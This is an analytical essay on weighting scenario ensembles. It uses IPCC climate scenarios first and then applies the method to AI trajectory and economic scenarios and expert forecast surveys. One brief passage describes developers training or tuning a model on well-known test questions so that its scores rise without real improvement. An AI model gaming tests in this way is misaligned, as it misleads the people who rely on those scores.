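The model and the study with the most scenarios shift the median year for net-zero greenhouse gases in opposite directions. Many ENGAGE scenarios don't reach net zero before 2100 because of how the study was designed, so the late median partly reflects that design. The median year for net-zero carbon dioxide is steadier because REMIND and MESSAGE both happen to lie close to it. Several other models give quite different years but have too few scenarios to move the median, so its stability doesn't show that the models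 agree.

REMIND had a large effect on other figures too. The IPCC reported that greenhouse gas emissions fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030 in the median C1 scenario, and governments included this number in their 2022 Sharm el-Sheikh agreement. Without REMIND, the reduction would have been 50%, because REMIND's scenarios cut emissions slowly at first and faster later. Also without REMIND, the median fall by 2050 would have been 83% instead of 95% for coal use, and 29% instead of 43% for gas use. In 16 of the 27 findings that Sognnaes and Peters examined, the published median was closer to the dominant model's median than to the median of all the other models combined.

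REMIND usually has the most scenarios in category C1, and MESSAGE has the most in C2, which allows a larger overshoot. A difference between the two categories may therefore come more from the models than from the overshoot, which can mislead people who compare climate targets.

Diversity weights only slightly reduce the dominance of a few models and studies. Beath and colleagues measured dominance among models by squaring each model's share of the ensemble and adding the squares, which gives 1 if a single model supplies every scenario. Weighting lowered this index by 8 to 9% for models in C1 and C2, and by 11% for studies in C1. The supplement to *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* reports results for other variables and radii. The median date for net-zero greenhouse gases in C1 still came earlier, but some other results, such as natural gas use, depended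 on the settings. Nearly all the settings made the ensemble less balanced in its assumptions about climate policy.

### Why the weights are not probabilities

The relevance term shows most clearly how these weights differ from probabilities. When Beath and colleagues study C1, the category of scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, they give every other scenario a weight of zero, though they obviously don't believe the world is certain to meet that limit. The weights describe how much each C1 scenario should count in a summary of C1 scenarios, and they would be the same whether the chance of meeting the limit were 50% or one in a thousand.

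A high-quality scenario can still be unlikely. For example, it could match 2019 emissions perfectly and then assume that every government adopts a heavy carbon tax the following year. Researchers could include feasibility in their judgement of quality, and the Sixth Assessment did score scenarios by how unprecedented their social and technical changes would be. Such scores come closer to probabilities, but they don't estimate the chance that the changes will happen.

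Weighting for diversity can even favour improbable scenarios. In the example above, the lone scenario for 2060 has as much weight as the three for 2090 combined because nobody else produced one like it. A reader can accept that 50% weight and still think such rapid cuts have only a 5% chance, without contradiction. If another team adds an equally unusual scenario that reaches net zero in 2040, the weight of the 2060 scenario falls from a half to a third and the mean moves to 2063, although nothing but the collection has changed. Beath and colleagues warn that diversity weights could favour scenarios with technologies at the edge of realism, and could encourage modellers to produce more of them.

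The weights also treat agreement as repetition. This is right if three teams copied each other's assumptions, but if they worked independently and still arrived at 2090, their agreement might be a reason to take that date more seriously. Beath and colleagues accept that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant, but their formula compares only results, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

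Climate model weights are better suited to estimating probabilities because they depend on how well each model reproduces measurements, and researchers can at least test the resulting temperature ranges for calibration by treating one model as the truth. The probabilities apply to those ranges and are conditional on an emissions scenario. A weight of 44% doesn't mean a model has a 44% chance of being correct, since every model is wrong in some respects.

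Survey researchers also use weights to correct unbalanced samples. If a poll reaches too many pensioners, they can lower the weight of each pensioner's answer until the age groups match the census. This works because they know the population they want to represent. As Sognnaes and Peters point out, nobody knows the equivalent population for emissions scenarios. It could be every published scenario, or every plausible future, including those nobody has modelled. Without knowing which, researchers have no correct weighting to aim for.

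### What the ensemble leaves out

Weighting cannot add a scenario that is missing from the set. In the example with four scenarios, the weighted mean year for reaching net zero is 2075, but each scenario reaches it about 15 years before or after that date.

Nappo describes a large gap in the Sixth Assessment's database. About 90% of the scenarios assume the "middle of the road" storyline, SSP2, and few assume a world of regional rivalry or fossil-fuelled development. The middle half of the scenarios have a population of around 9 billion in 2100, while the United Nations projection that the IPCC cited for comparison had a median of nearly 11 billion. Modellers may consider SSP2 the most plausible storyline, but Nappo also suspects a selection effect. A model that assumes severe conflict is less likely to find a way to meet a strict temperature limit, and if it finds none, it adds no scenario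 to the database. The strategies that remain may work only in a fairly cooperative world, which is a problem for a government planning for a less cooperative one.

The modellers are also an unrepresentative group. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) found that a small number of men working in Western Europe and the United States dominate this kind of modelling, and suggested that climate negotiations may have missed solutions that other people would have proposed. Diversity weights can give an unusual scenario from this group more influence, but they can't show what a different group would have written.

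Nappo concludes that the average scenario and the interquartile range in these ensembles have "no probabilistic significance whatsoever". That seems right if it means one can't read probabilities directly from scenario counts. The scenarios could still inform someone's degree of belief, as a set of worked-out possibilities, but that person would have to judge how likely the scenarios' assumptions are.

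### Choosing a weighting to suit a story

People could pick whichever date in the net-zero table suits them. A company that wants more time could give each model equal weight and report a date after 2100, while a campaign group could give each study equal weight and report 2085. Both would be using real data and a method they could defend. Beath and colleagues recognise that people could use weights to support a "preferred narrative", and they ask researchers to publish their choices and the reasons for them.

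Publishing the weighting choices helps only if readers can also see the results of the alternatives. Knutti and colleagues want anyone who weights climate models to show the unweighted results as well, try other measures and data, and check whether the weighting has made the range too narrow. They regard a conclusion that changes with each reasonable choice as a sign of excessive weighting. Choosing the weights before seeing the results would offer further protection.

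Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones, because they give the most influence to the teams with the most scenarios. Their only advantage is that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Sognnaes and Peters suggest relying less on medians, reporting the full range of results, explaining how that range depends on models and assumptions, and checking whether a finding holds without any single model or study.

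Some findings hold however the scenarios are weighted. In the Sixth Assessment's database, every scenario that limits warming to 1.5°C has emissions peaking before 2025. Nappo sees this as an argument from convergence. Modelling teams tried many ways to meet the limit, including some with delayed action, and none found one with a later peak. The argument is only as strong as the teams' independence and imagination, but it doesn't depend on how many scenarios each team submitted.

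A better collection of scenarios would need less correction. Nappo discusses two proposals by researchers who worked on past reports. One would have a central body organise much of the modelling around agreed questions, so that the ensemble covers a proper variety of models and storylines. This would give that body power over which questions matter, reviving the old worry about neutrality. The other would open the database while teams are still submitting, so that they could see the gaps and fill them. But teams that can see each other's results may also adjust their own to match, which would make agreement weaker evidence. Even supporters of a central body accept that their database would not be "a random statistical sample of all hypothetical scenarios".

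## Applying credibility weights to AI scenarios

Climate researchers had 1,202 vetted scenarios to summarise for the Sixth Assessment. Four current sets of AI scenarios, from the OECD, the British government, the Centre for Future Generations and the Anthropic Institute, contain 17 in total, none with a probability. To decide which of the 17 deserve most attention, a finance ministry official might borrow the climate researchers' formula, which multiplies a scenario's relevance by its quality and divides by how much it repeats others. Some parts of the formula work better for AI than others.

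### Why the published sets give no likelihoods

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) is a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on economic policy. The paper describes four paths for the most capable AI systems. The last column of the table gives the growth assumed for each path in METR's measure of the length of software task that an AI can finish.

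| Trajectory | AI systems in 2030 | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much help | Doubles once more, then stops growing |
| Progress slows | Finish clearly defined tasks that take people hours or days | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Progress continues | Do many month-long professional tasks on a computer, with high-level direction | Doubles every seven months |
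| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to the four trajectories because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. They add that the trajectories don't cover every possibility, since AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. The nine experts they interviewed expected abilities consistent with the "slows" and "continues" trajectories, which is the closest the paper comes to a ranking. But the interviewers didn't ask for probabilities, and all the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

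The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence on AI's abilities and risks. It reproduces the OECD's four trajectories and notes "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

Bengio also co-chairs a panel of 40 scientists at the United Nations. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists short-, medium- and long-term developments, from early AI agents that handle real-world tasks to agents that improve themselves. The list has no dates or likelihoods. Its entries are successive stages of one path rather than alternatives, so credibility weights can't be divided among them. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

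The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it. Its researchers wanted policymakers to think through each future and the decisions that lead there, instead of asking which was most probable. They began with nine yes/no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster and whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival. Nine questions allow 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, including an arms race without automated AI research. Judgements about probability therefore affected which combinations were kept, but readers can't infer those judgements from the final set, because the team also dropped some combinations only because they were less useful.

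In September 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues ran one model of the American economy with three sets of assumptions to produce three scenarios. They assign no probabilities to them because they want to compare the consequences of different assumptions, not to predict which will hold.

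| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work in which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task (natural logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Product of the three | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.240 |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

A gain of 0.30 raises output per task by about 35%, and a gain of 0.80 more than doubles it. Each of the three extreme assumptions is 2.5 to 3 times the modest one, but because they multiply, the effect on GDP is 20 times as large.

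These bodies had different reasons for leaving out likelihoods. If Hobbs and colleagues are right that the evidence is too weak to support likelihoods, a formula that uses the same evidence probably won't produce reliable ones either. The Centre for Future Generations and the Anthropic Institute left them out because they had another purpose, so someone else might still estimate them.

### Relevance carries over easily

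An official can decide which scenarios are relevant to her question without knowing how likely they are. For a question about tax revenue, she could give the Anthropic Institute's scenarios a relevance of 1, because they contain paths for GDP, wages and unemployment. She might give the OECD's trajectories 0.5, because they describe what AI can do and she would have to work out the effect on wages herself. A defence ministry would give the economic scenarios a low relevance, because they exclude catastrophic risks, and would look instead at the Centre for Future Generations' arms race scenario, which can end in open war or a long standoff.

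The same scenario can be useful for one task and misleading for another. The Government Office for Science assumes no intervention by the British government in any of its five scenarios, so that officials can test policies against them. But someone forecasting what Britain will be like in 2030 should expect the government to intervene before then.

### What a scenario could be checked against

In the climate formula, a scenario's quality depends partly on how well it matches past emissions. The obvious records to compare AI scenarios against are computing power, task length, revenue and adoption.

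Computing power has the longest record. The *Safety Report* plots the computation used to train leading models since 2012, which has recently grown about fivefold a year for the largest ones. The Centre for Future Generations assumes that the largest training run initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in its "Plateau" scenario and 3.5 in "Take-off", with slower growth later. All five of its scenarios would therefore lose weight in a strict comparison with the record, "Plateau" most of all. But the Centre chose lower rates because it expects electricity, chips and data to become scarcer, which the past record can't confirm or refute. It also warns that training runs may be as large in a scenario with gradual progress as in one with rapid progress, so a scenario could match the computing record and still be badly wrong about AI's future capabilities.

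Task length is closer to what people want to know, and METR's record goes back to systems from 2019. Hobbs and colleagues start from GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, which had a 50% chance of finishing a 137-minute task. (They also give 217 minutes, probably a misreading of 2 hours 17 minutes.) The figure for February 2026 is between four and five hours on all four trajectories. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's actual figure that month was about 12 hours, which the "continues" trajectory doesn't reach until around the start of 2027.

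The measurement had thus exceeded the upper limit of "progress stalls" in the month the OECD published that scenario. This rules out the numbers Hobbs and colleagues chose for a stall, though AI could still stall later and at a higher level. The check is nearly useless for ranking the four trajectories, because they start from the same point and had barely separated after six months, so they all missed by about the same amount.

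The record also covers a narrow range of work. METR's researchers used 170 research and software tasks, which lacked the incomplete information and need for coordination that complicate real projects. Hobbs and colleagues report that other abilities have grown at different rates, with doubling times of 2.5 months for scientific questions and 20 months for driving without human intervention. A scenario's rating could therefore depend on which ability a researcher checks.

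Revenue and adoption have even shorter histories. The *Safety Report*'s estimates of AI companies' revenue begin in 2023, and a trajectory defined by capabilities, like the OECD's, doesn't imply a particular revenue. The economic scenarios include adoption, but Korinek and colleagues start all three from the same measurements. In each scenario, AI can affect 14% of work in mid-2026, and people use it for 10% of that work. The assumed gain per task differs, so the product of the three numbers, which drives productivity, is 0.0042 in the modest scenario and 0.0063 in the extreme one. National statistics are too imprecise to distinguish the two.

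Climate researchers test their weights by treating each model in turn as the truth. If the extreme AI scenario is the truth, the other two will both be close to economic data from mid-2026, but by 2030 they will fall short of its GDP gain by 24 and 30 percentage points. Weights based on the mid-2026 data could not reveal those shortfalls in advance. Korinek and colleagues make the same point about the job market, where AI's effects have been fairly small so far. This is consistent with both a future in which the effects stay small and the early stage of an extreme one. Almost all of the divergence between their scenarios comes after 2027.

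### Few independent sources

The diversity term is easy to apply to the OECD's four trajectories. The *Safety Report* also contains them, so pooling the two publications would include each trajectory twice, and the formula cancels out the duplicates.

Other links between the sets are harder to measure. The *Safety Report*, the OECD, the British government and the UN panel all use METR's task-length trend. They also use figures on computing power from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, as do the Centre for Future Generations' projections. The Centre also took its upper limits for training runs partly from *AI 2027*.

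The same people also advised several of the teams. The OECD interviewed nine people, including Bengio, and acknowledged the *Safety Report*'s writers in its paper. The Centre for Future Generations received comments from Hobbs and Docherty, the OECD paper's first two authors, and from Kokotajlo and Lifland of *AI 2027*. The Centre also consulted Tom Davidson. Korinek and colleagues use his model of rapid AI progress and *AI 2027* as benchmarks for their extreme scenario.

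The climate formula can't quantify these links because it compares only results and has no input for who talked to whom. It also needs the same variables, in the same units, for every scenario. The OECD scores nine abilities from 1 to 5, the British government rates six different factors, and the Centre for Future Generations projects computing power and performance on a test of AI research. The Anthropic Institute's results are in GDP, wages and jobs. None of these variables appears in every set, so a researcher would have to judge without the formula whether "Plateau" and "progress slows" are nearly the same scenario.

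She could instead base the diversity term on shared data and advisers, which the publications disclose. That would help her tell copying from independent agreement, but she would still have to decide how much a shared source matters. Hobbs and colleagues drew four very different futures from one trend line, so two teams that use METR's data need not agree about what comes next. But both would share any error in the data. If METR's tasks overstate what AI can do in ordinary workplaces, four of these publications contain the same mistake, and their agreement about AI's current abilities is little more evidence than one of them alone would provide.

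### What climate researchers have and AI researchers lack

No model connecting computing power to AI's abilities, and then to its effects on society, is as trusted as the physical models of climate. AI researchers have scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's technical scores improve with more computation. These laws have held over a wide range of model sizes, but they don't predict how useful a model will be. The *Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

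The link from AI's abilities to its economic effects is no more certain. The United Nations panel collected forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over ten years to a roughly tenfold rise in output if machines take over all work. The panel also reports that, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, most of the experts' disagreement about the economy remained even when they assumed the same scenario of AI progress. Even perfect weights for the OECD's trajectories would therefore leave much of the finance ministry's question unanswered.

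Any weighting of AI scenarios is fragile because there are few scenarios and their definitions change. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same in every climate scenario, but the British AI scenarios treated AI's effect on jobs as part of "adoption" in 2023 and as a separate factor in 2026. Anyone who wants to check the 2023 scenarios against events must first decide what each scenario implies about each factor separately.

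Forecasts of task length need to define a month. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating when tasks reach 43,830 minutes, which is a calendar month, including nights and weekends. A month of full-time work is about 10,000 minutes. If task length doubles every seven months, AI will reach the calendar month about 15 months after the working month. The *Safety Report* projects a 125-fold increase in training computation by 2030 in one place and a 3,000-fold increase in another. At fivefold growth a year, these increases would take three and five years, respectively.

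Like governments responding to the odds of high emissions, AI developers can react to forecasts, but they can also influence the measurements. Hobbs and colleagues describe how developers may train a model on the questions in a well-known test, or tune it to do well on that test, which raises its score without making it more useful. A high-emitting country can't change temperature readings this way. Once people use a test to decide which AI scenarios to believe, companies that profit from one of them have another reason to aim for a high score.

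### Can researchers compare models instead?

Korinek and colleagues have removed part of this difficulty by putting very different forecasts on a common scale. Their modest scenario gives a GDP gain slightly above an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu. The substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023, and the extreme one is in line with research on AI that can do nearly all human work. Two people who disagree about GDP in 2030 can learn more from the institute's online tool than from comparing stories, because they can use it to find out whether they differ about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it or how much it will help with each task.

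Korinek and colleagues cite two other quantified models: Davidson's 2023 model, which centres on computing power, and a 2025 integrated assessment model by Erdil and others, a type also used in climate research. Researchers could give several models the same inputs and see how much the results differ. They could also run each model many times with inputs drawn from probability distributions, as Huard and colleagues' sources did for emissions. This would produce a probability distribution for GDP, with assumptions that readers could inspect.

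Such a comparison would be worth doing, but it wouldn't yet show how much weight each model deserves. The Anthropic Institute's model takes AI's abilities in 2030 as an input, so someone still has to assign them a probability. It also leaves out an important feedback, in which AI speeds up research that then lets AI automate more work. Even in the extreme scenario, AI raises the model's stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore can't generate the explosive growth that Davidson, Korinek and others describe in a separate paper. Comparing a model that has this feedback with one that lacks it would show how much the results depend on it. Data could favour one model over the other only once the feedback was strong enough to measure, and by then a forecast would be less useful.

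### An illustrative weighting

Suppose the finance ministry official decides to weight the OECD's four trajectories anyway. The following calculation illustrates how the method behaves and is not an estimate of what will happen. She considers all four trajectories equally relevant and sufficiently different, so only their quality affects the weights. To judge quality, she compares the pace each trajectory assumes with the pace so far, measured in doublings of task length per year.

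The growth rules in the OECD's table imply averages of 0.2 doublings a year for "stalls", 1.0 for "slows", 1.7 for "continues" and 2.4 for "accelerates". (The last figure covers the period until tasks reach a month in length, where Hobbs and colleagues stop.) For the pace so far, the UN panel cites a study that found a doubling time of four to seven months, or 3.0 to 1.7 doublings a year. Either end of that range could be the right standard, because a longer record smooths out lucky and unlucky measurements, while a recent one better reflects current methods.

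She calculates quality as exp(−d²), as in the climate formula. Here d is the gap between the assumed and observed pace, divided by a spread that she sets at one doubling a year. She then scales the results to add up to 100%.

| Trajectory | Equal weights | Seven-month standard | Four-month standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 25% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Progress slows | 25% | 26% | 2% |
| Progress continues | 25% | 43% | 20% |
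| Progress accelerates | 25% | 26% | 77% |

The weight of "accelerates" triples when she moves from the seven-month end of the published range to the four-month end. The ministry would plan mainly for AI that does long tasks under human direction if she used the seven-month standard, but for AI that can replace people in most office work if she used the four-month one. The British figures, which rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, imply a doubling time of about three months and would push the weights further in the same direction.

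Diversity can also change the result. Suppose she adds two of the British scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", in which AI progress also slows, and rates their quality the same as that of the OECD's "slows". If she treats all three as copies because they agree about AI's abilities, they share one scenario's weight and the table doesn't change. But the two British scenarios differ considerably in how many jobs AI displaces and how well security measures work. If she counts all three as distinct for that reason, slow progress rises from 26% to 52% under the seven-month standard, and "accelerates" falls from 26% to 17%.

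Her quality test has a deeper flaw, because it rewards a trajectory for assuming that the future will resemble the past. A world in which progress stops in 2028 would match every measurement until then. Hobbs and colleagues compare their "stalls" trajectory to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. An official applying the same kind of test in 1960 would have favoured ever-faster aircraft and given little weight to a plateau.

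## Asking experts how likely each AI scenario is

The finance ministry official's weights depended heavily on which past trend she chose as her standard. She could instead ask people who study AI or the economy how likely each scenario is. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, and also asked what would happen to growth, jobs and wealth in each scenario. With both sets of answers, she can check whether a group's forecasts are consistent with each other and how much they depend on the pace of AI progress.

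Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so the institute gave more weight to answers from the underrepresented kinds of economists. Weighting can't correct for everything. For example, people willing to spend a working day forecasting AI may expect more from it than their colleagues do.

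### Three possible worlds in 2030

The survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Helps laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | Shortens years of research to months or days |
| Software | Can do half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Can do almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Surpasses every freelance software engineer |
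| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes, more slowly than most people | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, not how widely people use it. Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts in 2030 would judge each scenario to be the best overall match for AI at that time. The table shows the average answers.

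| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI experts gave moderate and rapid progress a combined probability of 62%, and economists gave them 61%. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the two. A quarter of economists gave slow progress 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. For rapid progress, the corresponding figures were 7% and 20%.

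The answers also differed between surveys. The institute's monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In February 2026, the institute put the same three scenarios to the panel. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the 10% in the economic study, and gave slow progress 25%, compared with 40%. Some of the difference may come from timing, since the economic study had begun four months earlier, and some from who took part.

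### Combining scenario probabilities with conditional forecasts

If a forecaster gives each scenario a probability and an average growth rate, her overall forecast should be

E[growth] = P(slow) × E[growth | slow] + P(moderate) × E[growth | moderate] + P(rapid) × E[growth | rapid]

Here E is the mean, and the vertical bar means "given". The next table compares this weighted average with the economists' overall forecasts for yearly growth in American GDP. The forecasts are medians, and the weights are the economists' average probabilities.

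| Period | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Stated overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

The figures fit well. For the later period, the sum is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5, or 2.59%.

Even a larger gap would not have proved the economists inconsistent, because the rule applies to means and the survey asked for medians. Suppose there is a 40% chance of rapid progress, and growth will be exactly 7% if progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. The mean is 4%, but the median is 2%, because there is a 60% chance that growth will be 2%.

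Taking the median across a group can also break the rule. For example, suppose three people all expect 2% growth without rapid progress. They put the probability of rapid progress at 10%, 50% and 60%, and expect growth of 10%, 6% and 3%, respectively, if it happens. Their overall forecasts are 2.8%, 4.0% and 2.6%, so the median is 2.8%. But combining the median probability of rapid progress (50%) with the median growth forecasts (6% with rapid progress and 2% without) gives 4.0%.

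This may explain why the AI experts' overall growth forecast for 2045–2049 was lower than the weighted average of their forecasts for each scenario. Their median forecasts were 2.6% with slow progress, 4.0% with moderate progress and 5.3% with rapid progress. They gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 62%, so the weighted average of the medians is at least 3.5%, but their overall forecast was 3.0%. A quarter of them expected growth of 10% or more after rapid progress, and high forecasts like these raise a mean much more than a median.

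A weaker test works for medians too. Since one of the three scenarios must be the closest match, a forecaster's overall median should lie between her lowest and highest conditional medians. The institute invited experts and superforecasters who failed this test to revise their answers, and left out answers that still failed. It didn't give members of the public this chance, and about a third of them were excluded from the growth results, compared with 5 of the 69 economists. The institute also compared each overall forecast with the weighted average, but its published rule is very lenient. An overall forecast of 2.5% would be flagged only if the weighted average were more than 12.5 percentage points away.

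The formula also shows that the economists' growth forecast depends little on the scenario probabilities. If the official accepts their conditional forecasts for 2045–2049 but gives rapid progress a probability of 50%, moderate 30% and slow 20%, her overall forecast rises only from 2.6% to 3.0%. To explain why they expected modest effects even from very capable AI, the economists most often argued that businesses take decades to reorganise around a new technology, as they did with electricity. Some also cited an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

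Other outcomes differ more between scenarios. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 58.3% in the overall forecast and about 62% today. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the nation's wealth instead of 75%.

These differences between scenarios aren't necessarily effects of AI. The institute estimates that rapid progress would lead to about 10 million fewer jobs, mainly by comparing participation in the slow and rapid scenarios. It acknowledges that the two worlds would probably differ in other ways. A war that cut off the supply of chips, for example, could both slow AI and change how many people work. A conditional forecast describes the world we should expect if we learn that progress was rapid, which may differ from the world a government would get by speeding AI up.

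### Why only 5% of the variance lies between scenarios

The institute also measured how much of the uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. It used variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which one can split into two parts:

Var(growth) = E[Var(growth | scenario)] + Var(E[growth | scenario])

The first part is the average variance within a scenario, and the second measures how far apart the scenarios' mean growth rates are. Respondents gave a range of growth rates only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast, so the institute inferred the rest and treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

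For 2025–2029, the economists' combined forecasts have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.98 percentage points with rapid progress and 1.36 without it. The variance within scenarios is therefore 0.14 × 1.98² + 0.86 × 1.36², or about 2.14. Judging by the medians, expected growth is about one point higher with rapid progress, so the variance between scenarios is roughly 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12. That is about 5% of the total, close to the 5.1% the institute reports. For 2045–2049, the institute reports 5.3%.

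Knowing the scenario in advance would therefore barely help someone forecast growth. The standard deviation would fall from 1.49 to 1.36 if the official learned that progress would not be rapid, but it would rise to 1.98 if she learned that progress would be rapid, leaving her less sure about growth than before.

The result could have been different. The study's appendix gives an invented example in which two forecasters expect growth of 6% or 8% with rapid progress and around 2% without it, and are fairly sure of each figure. There, 89% of the variance is between scenarios.

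The institute then separated each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people. For 2025–2029, 79% of the variance comes from economists' own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 16% from disagreement between them about that growth. Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen contributes 5%, and disagreement about the scenarios only 0.3%. The institute takes this as evidence against Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

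The conclusion seems right for these economists, but the method understates the importance of AI progress. It merges slow and moderate progress, so it counts the difference between them as variance within a scenario, although the economists' largest disagreement about AI was between those two. If one uses the three median growth rates as means, keeping the scenarios separate raises the share of variance between scenarios to about 8.5%.

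The scenarios also combine progress in thinking, creative work and robotics, so two economists may both assume rapid progress but imagine machines with different abilities. In the calculation, this difference is counted as disagreement about the economy. The institute considers the effect limited because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

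Two other choices could also bring the forecasts for the three scenarios closer together. First, the institute capped growth at 10% when combining the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. This lowers the rapid scenario's average more than the others. Second, the scenarios describe AI only in 2030, even for the 2050 forecasts. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario, but at different times. Someone who believes this should forecast similar growth for all three.

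### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Scenarios matter much more for forecasts of disaster. LEAP's panelists were asked about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers from May and June 2026, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and a forecast of cybercrime.

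| Outcome | Slow progress by 2030 | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

In the panel's forecasts, rapid progress raises the risk of catastrophe by a factor of 12 for 2030 and 5 for the later dates. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this partly to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

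To get an overall risk, the official needs the scenario probabilities again. Suppose she uses the economists' 39%, 47% and 14%, and assumes that the risk with moderate progress lies between the other two. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then between 3.1% (0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × 2% + 0.14 × 10%) and 6.9% (the same sum with 10% for moderate progress). Rapid progress contributes 1.4 percentage points, between a fifth and nearly half of the total, although its probability is only 14%. Whether she gives rapid progress a probability of 10% or 20% therefore matters more here than it did for growth.

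The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts it at 15% by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

A survey about risks alone would give a one-sided picture of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers LEAP's next round of questions, which was about benefits. The forecasts include a ten-year rise in life expectancy and more than a million fewer deaths from diseases that nobody can yet eradicate.

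### A scale instead of stories

LEAP also asks how important AI will have become by 2040, using the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists divide a total probability of 100% among the levels.

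The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with those from the summer of 2025. In 2026 experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for the lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

Among those who answered both times, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most people changed their forecast by one level or less, but 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. Averaging the levels assumes that the step from credit cards to electricity is as large as the step from agriculture to the rise of humans, which is hard to justify.

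Unlike the three scenarios, the scale lets someone who expects little from AI choose a low level, and it doesn't tie progress in robotics to progress in writing novels. But it is vaguer, and people may still be arguing in 2040 about whether AI matters as much as electricity, whereas a company can test whether AI does half of its day-long programming jobs. The scale also doesn't measure whether AI's effects are good or bad, so the official couldn't use it to forecast tax revenue without asking more questions.

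### Was the slow scenario too fast?

The same three scenarios appeared in LEAP's first survey in 2025. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that even the slowest scenario required a great deal of progress and that respondents couldn't answer "none of these". Someone who expected AI to stagnate had to choose a world with household robots and AI that can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. Bouchard worried that such a high minimum would anchor respondents, pulling their estimates towards it, and thought a better set would include a scenario with little or no progress.

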